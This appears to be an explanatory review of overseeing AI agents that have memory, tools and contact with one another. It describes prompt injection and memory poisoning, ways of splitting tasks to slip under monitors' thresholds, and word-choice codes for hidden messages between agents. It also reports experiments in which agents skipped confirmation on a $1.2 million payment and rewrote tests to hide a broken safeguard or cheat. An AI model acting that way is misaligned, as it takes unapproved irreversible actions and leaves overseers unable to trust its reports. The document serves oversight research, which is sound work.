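# Overseeing communication between AI agents that have persistent memory and broad tool access

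## AI agents, their memory, their tools and the messages between them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or an email account, and takes in the result before planning the next step. Many agents now also keep notes between sessions, which gives them persistent memory, and exchange messages with other agents, some of which belong to other people. Oversight of such agents is the ability of the people responsible for them to see what the agents do, understand it, trace its cause and stop it. It is an open question whether the combination of memory, tools and contact with other agents creates a new oversight problem or repeats familiar problems of agent safety and computer security at a larger scale. Much of the answer depends on which file a message ends up in, what loads that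 file later, and who can edit it.

### The agent loop

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into planning, acting and observing. They consider the loop to be what makes a system an agent, so a system that answers one prompt and stops does not qualify.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into action. Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's invoices. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model produces a line of text that calls for a file search, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. A harness can also contain approval checkpoints,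 where the loop pauses until a person allows the next action. (Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for the add-on software that supplies tools and memory. In looser usage "harness" covers both.)

Every tool call passes through the harness, so a log kept there can record each one. But a shell command can start a program that keeps running after the loop has ended, and the log records only the command that launched it.

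### OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people install on their own computer or a rented server and connect to messaging apps such as Discord or WhatsApp. It makes a good running example because it keeps most of an agent's memory in plain text files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the version they tested in early 2026.

Each agent has a workspace, a folder in which some of the files hold instructions. AGENTS.md contains the operating rules, SOUL.md the persona and tone, TOOLS.md notes on the local set-up, and USER.md facts about the owner, the person who set the agent up and has authority over it. According to Shapira and colleagues, the harness placed these files in the model's input at every turn, a turn being one response to a message or a timer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a plain-language guide to the same agents, says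 that AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md enter automatically and that AGENTS.md contains an instruction to open SOUL.md and the agent's memory files. According to *Agent runtime*, a page of the documentation for a later version of OpenClaw, OpenClaw loads the files at the first turn of each session. In all three accounts, a sentence in one of these files reaches the model in session after session, whatever the session is about.

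The agent stores its memory in other files. MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and a dated log records what happened each day. A search tool finds old notes by meaning, even when the wording differs. From time to time, the agent rereads its logs and copies what seems important into MEMORY.md. When a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the harness prompts the agent to save anything worth keeping, then compresses the conversation into a summary.

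OpenClaw agents also run when nobody is talking to them. In the version that Shapira and colleagues tested, the harness started a turn, called a "heartbeat", every 30 minutes by default. During a heartbeat, the agent worked through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and could answer an email or run a script. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness hid from the owner. Cron jobs also ran tasks at set times.

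The agent could edit all of these files, its own operating instructions included. One conversation could therefore change the rules for every later one.

The developers have since redesigned much of this. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists AGENTS.md as a file that only humans write. It also describes an origin label (owner, agent, untrusted or system) on every entry in the memory index, stored in a database that the model cannot alter by writing prose. A background process called "dreaming" is now the main writer of MEMORY.md, and it excludes anything labelled untrusted (web pages, tool output, the words of strangers in a group chat) however often the agent has recalled it. The developers have also removed the checklist file. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes by default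 and which the owner can edit or delete.

All this is the builders' description of their own design, which is weaker evidence than an attack that someone tried and failed to carry out. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* acknowledges that the system does not fully track changes made through the shell, and that a session the owner has excluded from the memory pipeline can still edit workspace files if its tools allow it. So the "human only" label on AGENTS.md stops an agent from editing the file only if the owner has also restricted the agent's file and shell tools.

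### Where information can sit

Four places matter, and people often call all of them "memory".

| Place | How long it lasts | What it reaches | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text a model can take in at one time) | One session, or until the harness compresses it | One agent | Every message and tool result |
| Private persistent memory | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Later sessions of the same agent | The agent, its owner, and indirectly anyone whose words the agent writes down |
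| Shared store (any place that several agents can write to and read from) | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Every agent with access | Every agent or person with write access |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) | Until the provider retrains or replaces the model | Every agent that runs on that model | Training |

Private memory and shared stores affect an agent only when their contents enter its context window. Until then, a harmful note does not change the agent's behaviour, so it cannot be detected by watching the agent. The model's weights affect how it processes all text, and an owner cannot edit them line by line as they could a stored note.

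*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, explains why the move from the context window to stored memory matters for safety. An agent that resets after each task needs checking only within that task, and it is well behaved if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. Once stored material carries over, a clean prompt is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the harm may already be in a file. The survey counts saved passwords, permissions, unfinished commitments and timers as stored state, as well as notes. These all carry over from one session to the next, so a login that the owner meant to lapse can keep working.

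Ding and colleagues ask what permits a stored item to influence an action, which users or tasks it applies to, where it came from, whether anyone can revise it or undo its effects, and whether it is evidence or something closer to a command. In their corpus, which they call a scoped map and not a census, researchers have worked far more on storing and retrieving such material than on governing or removing it.

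An agent's private memory can easily become shared. If two OpenClaw agents use the same workspace, each can read the other's notes. OpenClaw's command for forgetting a session works on one agent at a time, so the owner has to repeat the review for each agent that shares the folder.

### Tools, and the channels they open

A tool is a function that an agent can call to act outside its own text. The common ones are a browser, a shell (a command line through which the agent can run programs and write code), an email account and a package installer, which fetches software from public collections. Owners provide most of these for work, but all of them can carry messages. Email is the obvious example. A browser loads pages that another agent may have written, and it can post replies if it can fill in forms. A shell is the most general of these tools because it can write to any folder the agent has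 access to and contact any address the network permits. A package installer mainly brings in text and code, but an agent with a publishing account can also send them out. Counting only an agent's messaging apps therefore understates the number of ways it can communicate.

Package installation also lets an agent add tools that its owner never chose. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, writes that its agents found and installed a bridge to an email service without being told how. But in the academic paper on the same agents, Shapira and colleagues say setting up email took significant human assistance. The paper is more cautious and probably the better guide to what these agents could do unaided in early 2026.

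A designated channel is one that developers or owners gave agents to communicate through, such as a Discord server, an email account or Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Two technical standards support such channels. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to connect to outside tools such as calendars, email and file storage. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the think tank New America, compares it to a USB-C plug. The Agent2Agent protocol similarly standardizes exchanges between agents.

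An improvised channel is one that agents make out of something provided for another purpose. For example, two coding agents that have no messaging tool but work on the same files can use a file as a message board, with one leaving a remark in a comment and the other answering in the next comment. They may do this without breaking a rule or having anything to hide. For a monitor (a person, program or model that reads agents' actions, messages or reasoning and raises alarms), the main difference is that the owner of a designated channel knows where it is and can log it, whereas somebody has to discover an improvised one first.

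Both kinds of channel expose agents to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a message, web page or file as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. OpenClaw's files can declare who the owner is, but the model cannot verify from the text alone that a message comes from that person. Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is structural to these systems and that better engineering will not simply fix it. When the injected text is stored and affects later behaviour, the attack becomes memory poisoning.

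### What oversight consists of

Overseers first need to see what agents remember and do, and OpenClaw's text files help with this. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model remembers only what the system saves to disk, so an owner can read its memory by opening the files. The audit ledger, which logs activity, is less detailed. It stores identities, the order of events, actions and outcome codes, but no prompts, message bodies, command arguments or file names, and queries cover only the past 30 days. Someone with only the ledger could learn that an agent used a tool at ten past two and that the call succeeded. The text of the exchanges is in the session transcripts, which OpenClaw stores separately.

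Understanding what an agent does is harder than seeing it. New America points out, about human approval in general, that a person who approves an action without knowing how the agent arrived at it may only be watching a mistake happen. Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it if the harness exposes it. OpenClaw lets owners set how much the model reasons and hide the reasoning from the chat.

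Attribution means identifying which agent, at which step, caused an outcome. It relies on provenance, a record of where a message or memory entry came from and on whose authority. OpenClaw links some memory entries to the sessions that produced them, but handwritten notes and an agent's direct edits may lack these links. For MEMORY.md as a whole, OpenClaw records only the time and session of the latest tracked write, which can be a later write that had nothing to do with the outcome.

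Stopping an agent can mean anything from refusing an approval to shutting it down. Memory is a poor tool for this because it can preserve a note such as "ask before paying" but, as OpenClaw's developers warn, it "does not enforce policy". They direct owners to approval settings and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can touch. The power to stop agents also depends on who runs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One administrator can halt everything in a single-organisation system, but no single organisation can halt a whole shared platform.

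### One message over a week

Suppose agents A and B belong to two firms that produce a weekly sales report together. On Monday, A emails B to say that the report script has moved and to ask B to fetch the new one from a given web address before the next run. A's owner may have moved the script, A may have made an error, or someone may have planted the instruction in a web page that A had read. B receives the same email in each case.

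B reads the email during a routine check and adds a line with the new address to Monday's log. A monitor reading this session sees an assistant filing a note. Under the early 2026 design, B could also copy the line into MEMORY.md, quite possibly without the sender's name. When the session ends, its context window is lost.

A week later, B's owner asks for the report. B finds the line in its memory, runs a shell command that downloads the script, and executes it. The context window now contains a genuine request from the owner and a note from B's own file. A filter that scans incoming messages for suspicious instructions finds nothing, because A has sent nothing that day. Ding and colleagues argue that in situations like this, filtering the current prompt cannot repair harm already stored in memory.

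OpenClaw's newer design would interrupt the sequence in several places. If the harness labels the email's content untrusted, dreaming will not move the note into MEMORY.md. A week later, the note can reach B only if B searches for it or a helper agent finds it in the old records. OpenClaw can run this helper before a reply when a message seems to refer to the past. Either way, the note arrives marked as untrusted. If B itself writes the line into MEMORY.md during that turn, the harness marks the entire file untrusted and stops loading it automatically, including everything else in it. Owners can also exclude email-triggered sessions from dreaming.

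OpenClaw's developers acknowledge a weak point in the labels. Content marks the rest of a turn as tainted only if the tool that fetched it declares that its results come from the network. A mail program that B runs from the shell might not declare this. If the owner started the turn, B's summary of the email would then carry the label "agent", and dreaming accepts entries with that label.

An investigator who starts from the shell command can find its time and outcome in the ledger and its text in the transcript. The investigator then has to trace the command back through a memory search, a line in a log and an email to A's records, which belong to another firm. An approval checkpoint on shell commands would have paused B at the right moment, but the person approving would have seen a routine download for a report that the owner had requested. If B has meanwhile passed the address on to a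 third agent, cleaning B's files does not remove that agent's copy.

### Three senses of "distinct"

People who call this a distinct problem can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may do nothing for another.

They may mean a new kind of failure, one that could not occur in an agent working alone. Shapira and colleagues argue that communication between agents creates situations with no single-agent counterpart. In one possible example they describe, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, took them for the work of a second copy of itself, and began posting source code to compare the two. Running the same agents with the same memory and tools, but without contact, would test this claim. If an agent working alone made the same mistake when rereading its own log, the failure would come from its memory or the model, and contact would only have triggered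 it.

Or they may mean an old failure that has become larger or longer-lasting. Prompt injection works on a single agent with no memory, but memory can let it survive the session, and contact with other agents can let it spread to them. To measure the effect of memory, researchers would repeat the same attack with and without wiping the agents' memory between sessions, and count how many later sessions it affects in each case. Removing the agents' tools would isolate another kind of growth, because without tools a bad message can lead only to bad text. If the tests show only that the same failure has grown, more of the existing remedies might be enough.

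The remaining possibility is an old failure that the usual safeguard no longer works against, like the message filter in the example of A and B. To test for this, researchers would run the same attack against the same filter or monitor, first on agents with memory, tools and contact and then with each of these removed in turn, and compare the share of attacks caught. Counting successful attacks on undefended agents is not enough, because the experiment has to include the safeguard. Reid and colleagues make a claim of this type about organisations, arguing that some failures arise between agents in places that no single organisation's controls can reach.

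A single comparison can't show that a failure comes from the combination of memory, tools and contact between agents. Each of the three can be present or absent, which makes eight possible set-ups. If a failure disappears when researchers remove memory but persists when they remove only tools or only contact, it is a memory problem that happened to appear in a group of agents. A failure is evidence that the combination matters only if it disappears whichever of the three they remove.

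Whether a failure is distinct is also separate from whether it will last. Shapira and colleagues divide failures into contingent ones, which better engineering would probably remove, and fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. They admit that the boundary is not always clear. OpenClaw's developers rebuilt its memory within months of that study, so a failure in the early 2026 release may already be obsolete even if it was new in kind. Prompt injection is an old failure, but by Shapira and colleagues' argument it will outlast many redesigns of the software around the model.

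## Theoretical arguments for and against a distinct oversight problem

Most of the case for a distinct oversight problem is argument, much of it in two long surveys. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that groups of agents bring risks that work on single agents will not necessarily remove. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) deliberately focuses on threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have observed yet. Such arguments can show how a failure would happen, but not how often failures occur.

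### Memory separates cause from effect

In the weekly sales report example, Agent B saved a web address on Monday and ran the script from it a week later. A monitor that checks one session at a time could approve both sessions, because the message containing the instruction is in the first and the resulting action is in the second.

*OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems, adds that an attacker can split an instruction into fragments that each look harmless. For example, one note might give the address where backups go, another might schedule them for Fridays, and a third might include the folder with the passwords. Checking every combination in advance is impractical, because an agent with 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

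But the fragments have no joint effect until they are in the context window together. A monitor that reads the whole window just before each risky action can judge them together, however many notes the agent has stored. It may still not know who wrote each note, because a stranger's note can look just like the owner's. The argument therefore applies most strongly to monitors that see only single sessions and have no record of where notes came from.

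Delayed action is therefore an old kind of attack that gets past a common safeguard. Palo Alto Networks compares it to a logic bomb, hidden code that does nothing until some condition triggers it. The attack also doesn't require a second agent, since the company was describing OpenClaw as a single agent.

### Tools turn text into action and open channels

An agent with tools can act on its model's output without a person's involvement. Unless the harness has an approval checkpoint, the action can be stopped only in the moment between the model's output and the tool call. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even one that looks harmless because it only loads an image.

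Agents' tools can also carry messages, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count agents as interacting even when they only change a shared environment. Ten agents that share 12 folders and documents form 90 ordered pairs of sender and receiver. Each pair could use any of the 12, so there are 1,080 possible routes, and a complete log of the agents' chat server would cover none of them.

A possible route becomes a channel only if the receiving agent looks in the right place and understands what it finds. In ordinary software, that takes an agreement between the programmers. Language models need much less, since any agent that opens a file can understand a comment written in plain English. Incident reports from 2026 describe agents that improvised channels.

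Security researchers have long known that information can flow around the official routes, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work on the subject from 1976. An organisation that owns all the places its agents share can log every write to them, whichever tool made it. But this produces a lot of text to sort through, most of it ordinary work, and doesn't cover places that belong to someone else.

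### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are each safe can form an unsafe system. Suppose agent A can read the payroll and write summaries to a shared folder, and agent B can read that folder and email customers. A's owner has confirmed that A cannot send email, and B's owner has confirmed that B cannot open the payroll. A summary that mentions somebody's salary can still end up in an email to a customer, even if there is no attacker and neither agent breaks a rule, because the access controls on the payroll file do not apply to information copied into the summary.

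Both surveys cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that provides quantitative evidence for the argument. The researchers tried to get AI models to produce vulnerable computer code. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, was capable but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards bypassed was willing but less capable. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the objectionable parts to Llama, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. An overseer checking only Claude would have seen acceptable behavior.

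Both models are now obsolete, and the attacker in this experiment, rather than the models themselves, brought them together and planned the division of labour. Hammond and colleagues also appear to treat the result as an accumulation of abilities rather than emergence, in which a group does something not found in any of its parts. They call their discussion of emergence speculative and know of no case of collective agency among advanced agents such as those built on language models.

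Small errors can add up in the same way. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the text still supported the answers to ten factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, which someone inspecting any single rewrite might well accept. The test does not show that using several agents matters, because one agent rewriting its own text eight times could lose just as much.

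The argument also holds for some kinds of safety but not others. If no agent in a group has a network connection, the group has none either, however its members cooperate. This limit on what the agents are able to do still holds when they are combined. A guarantee that each agent refuses harmful requests depends on how the agent responds to what it sees, and the Jones experiment shows how easily that guarantee fails when someone splits up the request. Combining agents is therefore riskier for a developer who relies on good behaviour than for one who relies on hard limits, provided the second developer checks those limits for the whole group.

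### How a harmful item spreads

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, adapted a model from the study of infectious disease to agents that have memory and talk to each other. Time runs in rounds. In each round the agents form random pairs, with one agent asking a question and the other answering. An agent is a carrier if its memory contains the harmful item. A carrier that asks the question passes the item to a clean partner with probability β, and answerers never pass it back. Each carrier loses the item with probability γ per round. If c(t) is the share of agents that are carriers in round t, then

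c(t+1) = c(t) + βc(t)(1 − c(t))/2 − γc(t)

The middle term adds the new carriers. The probability that a pair consists of a carrier asking and a clean agent answering is c(1 − c), and the item then passes with probability β. We divide by 2 because there is one pair for every two agents. The last term subtracts the carriers that lose the item.

While carriers are rare, each one passes the item to about β/2 agents per round and keeps it for an average of 1/γ rounds, so each carrier creates about β/(2γ) new ones. If that number is above 1, the item spreads until the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/β; otherwise it dies out.

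When β = 0.4 and 1% of agents start as carriers, a carrier with γ = 0.3 keeps the item for just over three rounds and creates about 0.67 new carriers. With γ = 0.05, as with lasting memory, a carrier keeps the item for 20 rounds and creates 4 new carriers.

| Round | Carriers if γ = 0.3 | Carriers if γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 30 | 0.04% | 37% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 72% |
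| In the long run | 0% | 75% |

The item is equally persuasive in both columns, and only the time it stays in memory differs. If agents forget everything after each round (γ = 1), the item dies out whatever the value of β, and without contact (β = 0) it never spreads beyond its first carriers. In this model, where tools play no part, lasting spread therefore needs both memory and contact, which is the kind of dependence that would make their combination matter.

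Gu and colleagues tested the model in a now-dated simulation. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads images as well as text, and each had a short text history and an album of ten recent images. The researchers altered an image so that agents would pick it from the album whatever the topic and then produce a chosen harmful sentence. When the image started with one agent out of 256, about 98% of the agents were producing the sentence by round 24. In a run with one million agents, nearly all had done so before round 32, although the researchers had planted the image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computation. Ordinary written injections, which they tried for comparison, infected no agents. The simulation therefore shows that a specially made image could spread among agents built on one or two old models, but it is poor evidence that any harmful note would spread.

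Memory had a less simple effect than in the equation. The harmful image spread much more slowly when albums held only two images, because new images soon pushed it out. But it sometimes spread slightly more slowly with albums of ten than with albums of six, probably because the agents had more harmless images to choose from.

In the model, carriers misbehave only with some probability α, so if a share c of agents carry an item, the share visibly misbehaving is αc. If 75% of agents carry it and α is 0.1, only 7.5% visibly misbehave. In some of the failed attacks, the image spread readily between agents but few of them produced the exact harmful sentence, so these outbreaks would have looked small to a monitor that checked only behaviour.

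The equation leaves out several features of real systems. Real agents do not meet at random, and one that serves everybody, such as a scheduling assistant, could spread an item quickly, or stop the spread once its owner cleans it. The equation also treats all agents as equally susceptible and keeps the rates constant, so it doesn't account for people noticing an outbreak and deleting files. In a small group, luck can end an outbreak that the equation predicts will last. The largest omission is a shared store, because an agent that loses a note can pick it up again the next time it reads the store. Deleting a single shared entry might then be much more effective than cleaning agents one by one, which would achieve little.

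Even so, defenders in the model only have to reduce β to 2γ for the item to die out eventually. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.05, a filter that blocks three quarters of the transfers is enough. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets this condition.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a monitor gives each agent a daily suspicion score and raises an alarm when any agent's score reaches 10. Twenty agents divide a forbidden task so finely that each scores only 2. The monitor flags none of them, although their scores total 40.

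The obvious remedy, adding up the scores, causes false alarms in a large organisation. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, all harmless. Each scores 2 on one day in four, perhaps because a routine backup looks a little like data theft, and 0 on the other days. Their combined score is then about 500 on an average day, so an alarm set to go off at a total of 40 would go off every day.

The company can raise the threshold. If 20 of its agents divide the task, the expected total is 530. An alarm at 530 catches them on about half of the days when they are active, but also goes off on roughly one harmless day in seven. At 600, false alarms almost disappear, but the alarm catches the group on fewer than one active day in a hundred. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the agents' scores vary independently. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models and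 so to fail in similar ways. If a model update raised the share of harmless agents that score 2 from 25% to 30%, the total would rise by 100 points overnight.

The monitor does far better if it knows which 20 agents exchange messages and totals only their scores. The chance that 20 harmless agents would all score 2 on the same day is about one in a trillion. But an improvised channel hides which agents are communicating. Without that knowledge, the monitor cannot find the group by searching, because around 250 agents score 2 on any day and any 20 of them look the same as the group.

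The monitor could instead add up each agent's scores over time. A harmless agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 2 on ten days in a row, so agents that keep up the forbidden work soon stand out. But the monitor has to recognise the same agent from day to day. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most current deployments let agents use the login of a person or existing service, and some systems create agents for a single task and then discard them. A record of contacts and a stable identity for each agent would improve this monitor more than a better threshold would.

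### The case that this is ordinary security

Computer security has dealt with untrustworthy programs for half a century, mainly through measures that work without anyone having to understand the programs. Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975, each program gets only the access it needs for its task. Isolation stops a compromised program from reaching the others. Identity systems record which program did what. If these measures are in place, it matters much less what an agent has read, remembered or received from another agent.

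Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known application of this thinking to agents. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by collecting the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the attacker fools the model completely. Willison thinks users should avoid the combination rather than count on detecting attacks, since language models cannot reliably rank instructions by source. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

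(A filter that fails against theft can still succeed against spread. One success is enough for a thief, whereas an item that dies out in the Gu model may pass between agents many times first.)

Past incidents give this position some support. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found such an attack, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack, and he reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Palo Alto Networks, which added persistent memory to the trifecta as a fourth ingredient, also listed OpenClaw's faults at the time, including access to the entire file system, no approval before destructive commands, add-ons that ran with the agent's full privileges, and a memory that stored web pages and the owner's commands without distinguishing them. A security engineer in 1990 would have recognised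 nearly all of these faults. Unit 42, the same company's research group, compares the market for agent add-ons to that for mobile apps and browser extensions a decade ago. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a misconfigured database at that social network for agents exposed 1.5 million access tokens.

Even secret cooperation between agents is not necessarily a new problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that security analysts typically treat compromised machines as if a single powerful attacker controlled them all. A system that is safe under that assumption remains safe if its agents conspire.

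This case is strong but limited. The trifecta concerns data theft, but an agent can delete its owner's files or pay the wrong supplier without sending private information to anyone. Least privilege helps with these harms when the agent doesn't need the dangerous permission for its job, but often it does. For example, a bookkeeping agent that must be able to pay invoices can pay a false one. In its later post on Moltbook, Palo Alto Networks adds the question of whether an action is valid at this moment, separate from whether the agent has permission to perform it.

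Isolating an agent also limits its usefulness more than isolating most programs does. People install an assistant so that it can read their private mail, search the web and write to others, which together make up the whole trifecta. Hammond and colleagues doubt that zero-trust security, which verifies every request afresh, offers an acceptable balance between safety and usefulness in large groups of agents.

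The three parts of the trifecta can also be spread across several agents. For example, one agent reads private files, another browses the web, a third sends email, and they all share a folder. The group fails Willison's test even though each agent passes it. In principle, this is simple to fix by applying the test to every set of agents that can reach one another. An organisation that controls all of its agents and knows all of their channels can do this with ordinary methods. When the agents belong to different firms, no firm can see the full set of permissions, let alone remove one.

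Existing identity systems have a similar gap. They assign permissions to people and services with stable roles, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that they fit badly when one agent hands a task to another that exists for a few minutes. Several proposals would give each agent cryptographic keys to prove its identity, but two agents that communicate secretly could use the same keys to authenticate their hidden messages and keep an investigator from planting false ones.

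The ordinary-security position is still a good account of what one organisation should do. Its main weakness is that it assumes somebody has the knowledge and authority to do the same for the whole group.

### The case that readable text makes oversight easier

There is also an argument that memory and messages help oversight. If an agent's bad habit comes from a note, the owner can read the note, see when it appeared, delete it and run the agent again to see whether the behaviour stops. Nobody can look up the cause of a habit in a model's weights this way. Similarly, when several agents divide up a task, they have to write down some of the planning that a single model might do internally, and a monitor can read it before the next agent acts on it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, despite their warnings, recommend human-readable messages because they help with audits. On this view, a group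 of simple agents that write everything down could be easier to supervise than one very capable model that does the same work alone.

The argument is hard to dispute as a comparison with weights. But an agent's behavior still depends on its weights as well as its files. The same sentence in a file can lead one model to act and another to ignore it, so a person who has read every note still cannot be sure what the agent will do. The quantity of text is also a problem. If 1,000 agents each write 50 notes of 40 words a day, they produce two million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes about 133 hours, a full day's work for 17 people. In practice, other models would have to do most of the reading, and oversight would then depend on how well those models perform.

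A more fundamental objection is that text can be readable without revealing what it communicates. Two agents could agree that "begin" stands for 0 and "start" for 1. Sixteen such choices in a progress report can encode any one of 65,536 messages. An observer might notice odd word frequencies in a crude code, but agents using a more careful scheme can choose words so that the text follows the same probabilities as the model's normal output. No statistical test can then tell the difference without the secret key. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore maintain that seeing every message does not guarantee detecting coordination. The need to share a key in advance used to be a practical obstacle, but they cite a 2026 scheme that lets agents establish one covertly.

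Such communication is mathematically possible, but evidence on whether agents would take it up in ordinary use is so far limited. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite experiments in which models passed hidden messages while equally capable overseers monitored them, and others in which simple codes emerged during training that rewarded them. Reid and colleagues raise the less sinister possibility that messages between agents gradually become impossible for people to follow. They also warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of present models that may not last. Readable communication may be one of these properties, in which case developers would have to preserve it deliberately.

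The impossibility result applies only to overseers who read messages without changing them. An overseer can also reword each message before delivering it, which would destroy a code based on the choice between "begin" and "start". But the experiment with the news articles suggests that rewording reduces accuracy. A more modest rewrite might keep the facts and remove most of the capacity for hidden messages, though only testing could show how much accuracy would be lost for a given reduction in capacity.

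Where detection fails, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend designs that cap the harm an undetected conspiracy could do, which in practice means fewer permissions, tighter isolation and smaller budgets. The strongest theoretical argument that the problem is new therefore leads, at least in part, to the same remedies proposed by people who think it is old.

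## Controlled experiments on agent memory

The most direct way to test how memory affects an agent is to give it the same task twice, once with notes from earlier sessions and once without. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models from Anthropic's Claude family (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The experiments involved no attacker. The earlier sessions were harmless, and the agents wrote their own notes.

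### Harmless requests that became standing rules

In the main experiment, an agent first carried out a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a simulated user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note about the user. In a fresh session, the harness put this note in the agent's context window along with a much more serious task, where checking the details would reveal a reason to ask the user first. A judge model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

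After one chore, Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied the configuration in every run with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

Across 200 such scenarios, half from coding and half from everyday life, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about 80% of runs with notes and in fewer than 1% without. The notes all came from coding chores, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks, such as cancelling a home-care visit, as on coding tasks. In both conditions, the agent's instructions told it to be careful with risky or irreversible actions, so the notes outweighed a general warning.

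Liang and colleagues also wrote 100 scenarios in which no user was available and the agent could run an optional check by itself. The notes raised the share of unsafe actions from under 1% to at least 66% for Sonnet 4.6 and at least 35% for Opus 4.7. Nobody had told the agents to skip their own checks, so this result is harder to attribute to obedience than one where a user had said "you don't need to keep asking me", which can sound like a lasting preference.

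Another experiment concerned software tests, which compare a program's output with the expected answer. The agents spent ten sessions on programs that had been correctly updated but whose tests were out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. They then received 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program, which they could not edit, contained a broken safeguard. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Agents with notes often rewrote the test so that the broken program passed. In one case, the program gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role. The five Claude models hid this defect in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of 15 runs without memory.

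In 79% of the tests that hid a defect, the agent had changed the expected answer to the program's faulty answer. A search for deleted tests would miss this edit. The test would also fail if someone later fixed the program.

| Model | Acted without asking: no memory | With transcript | With own note | Hid a defect: no memory | With transcript | With own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | <1% | 33% | 81% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
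| Opus 4.7 | <1% | 11% | 49% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 6% | 9% | 38% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | <1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The first three columns of figures cover the 100 coding scenarios in which the agent could ask a user questions. Fable 5's figures for hidden defects are low partly because its safety filter ended many of those sessions early, and Liang and colleagues counted the ended sessions as harmless.

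The same test-repair notes also raised cheating rates on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. Liang and colleagues conclude that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory. The pattern does not extend to Fable 5, the strongest Claude model they tested, whose rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

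Some of the increase also comes from how cheating was counted. A run that reached 300 messages without finishing counted as not cheating, and memory changed how many runs finished. Among finished runs, Opus 4.7 cheated in 88% without notes and 95% with them, so most of its 19-point increase came from more runs finishing. The effect on Opus 4.8 remains large among finished runs, where its cheating rate rose from 60% to 95%. Fable 5's rate also rose on this measure, from 22% to 34%.

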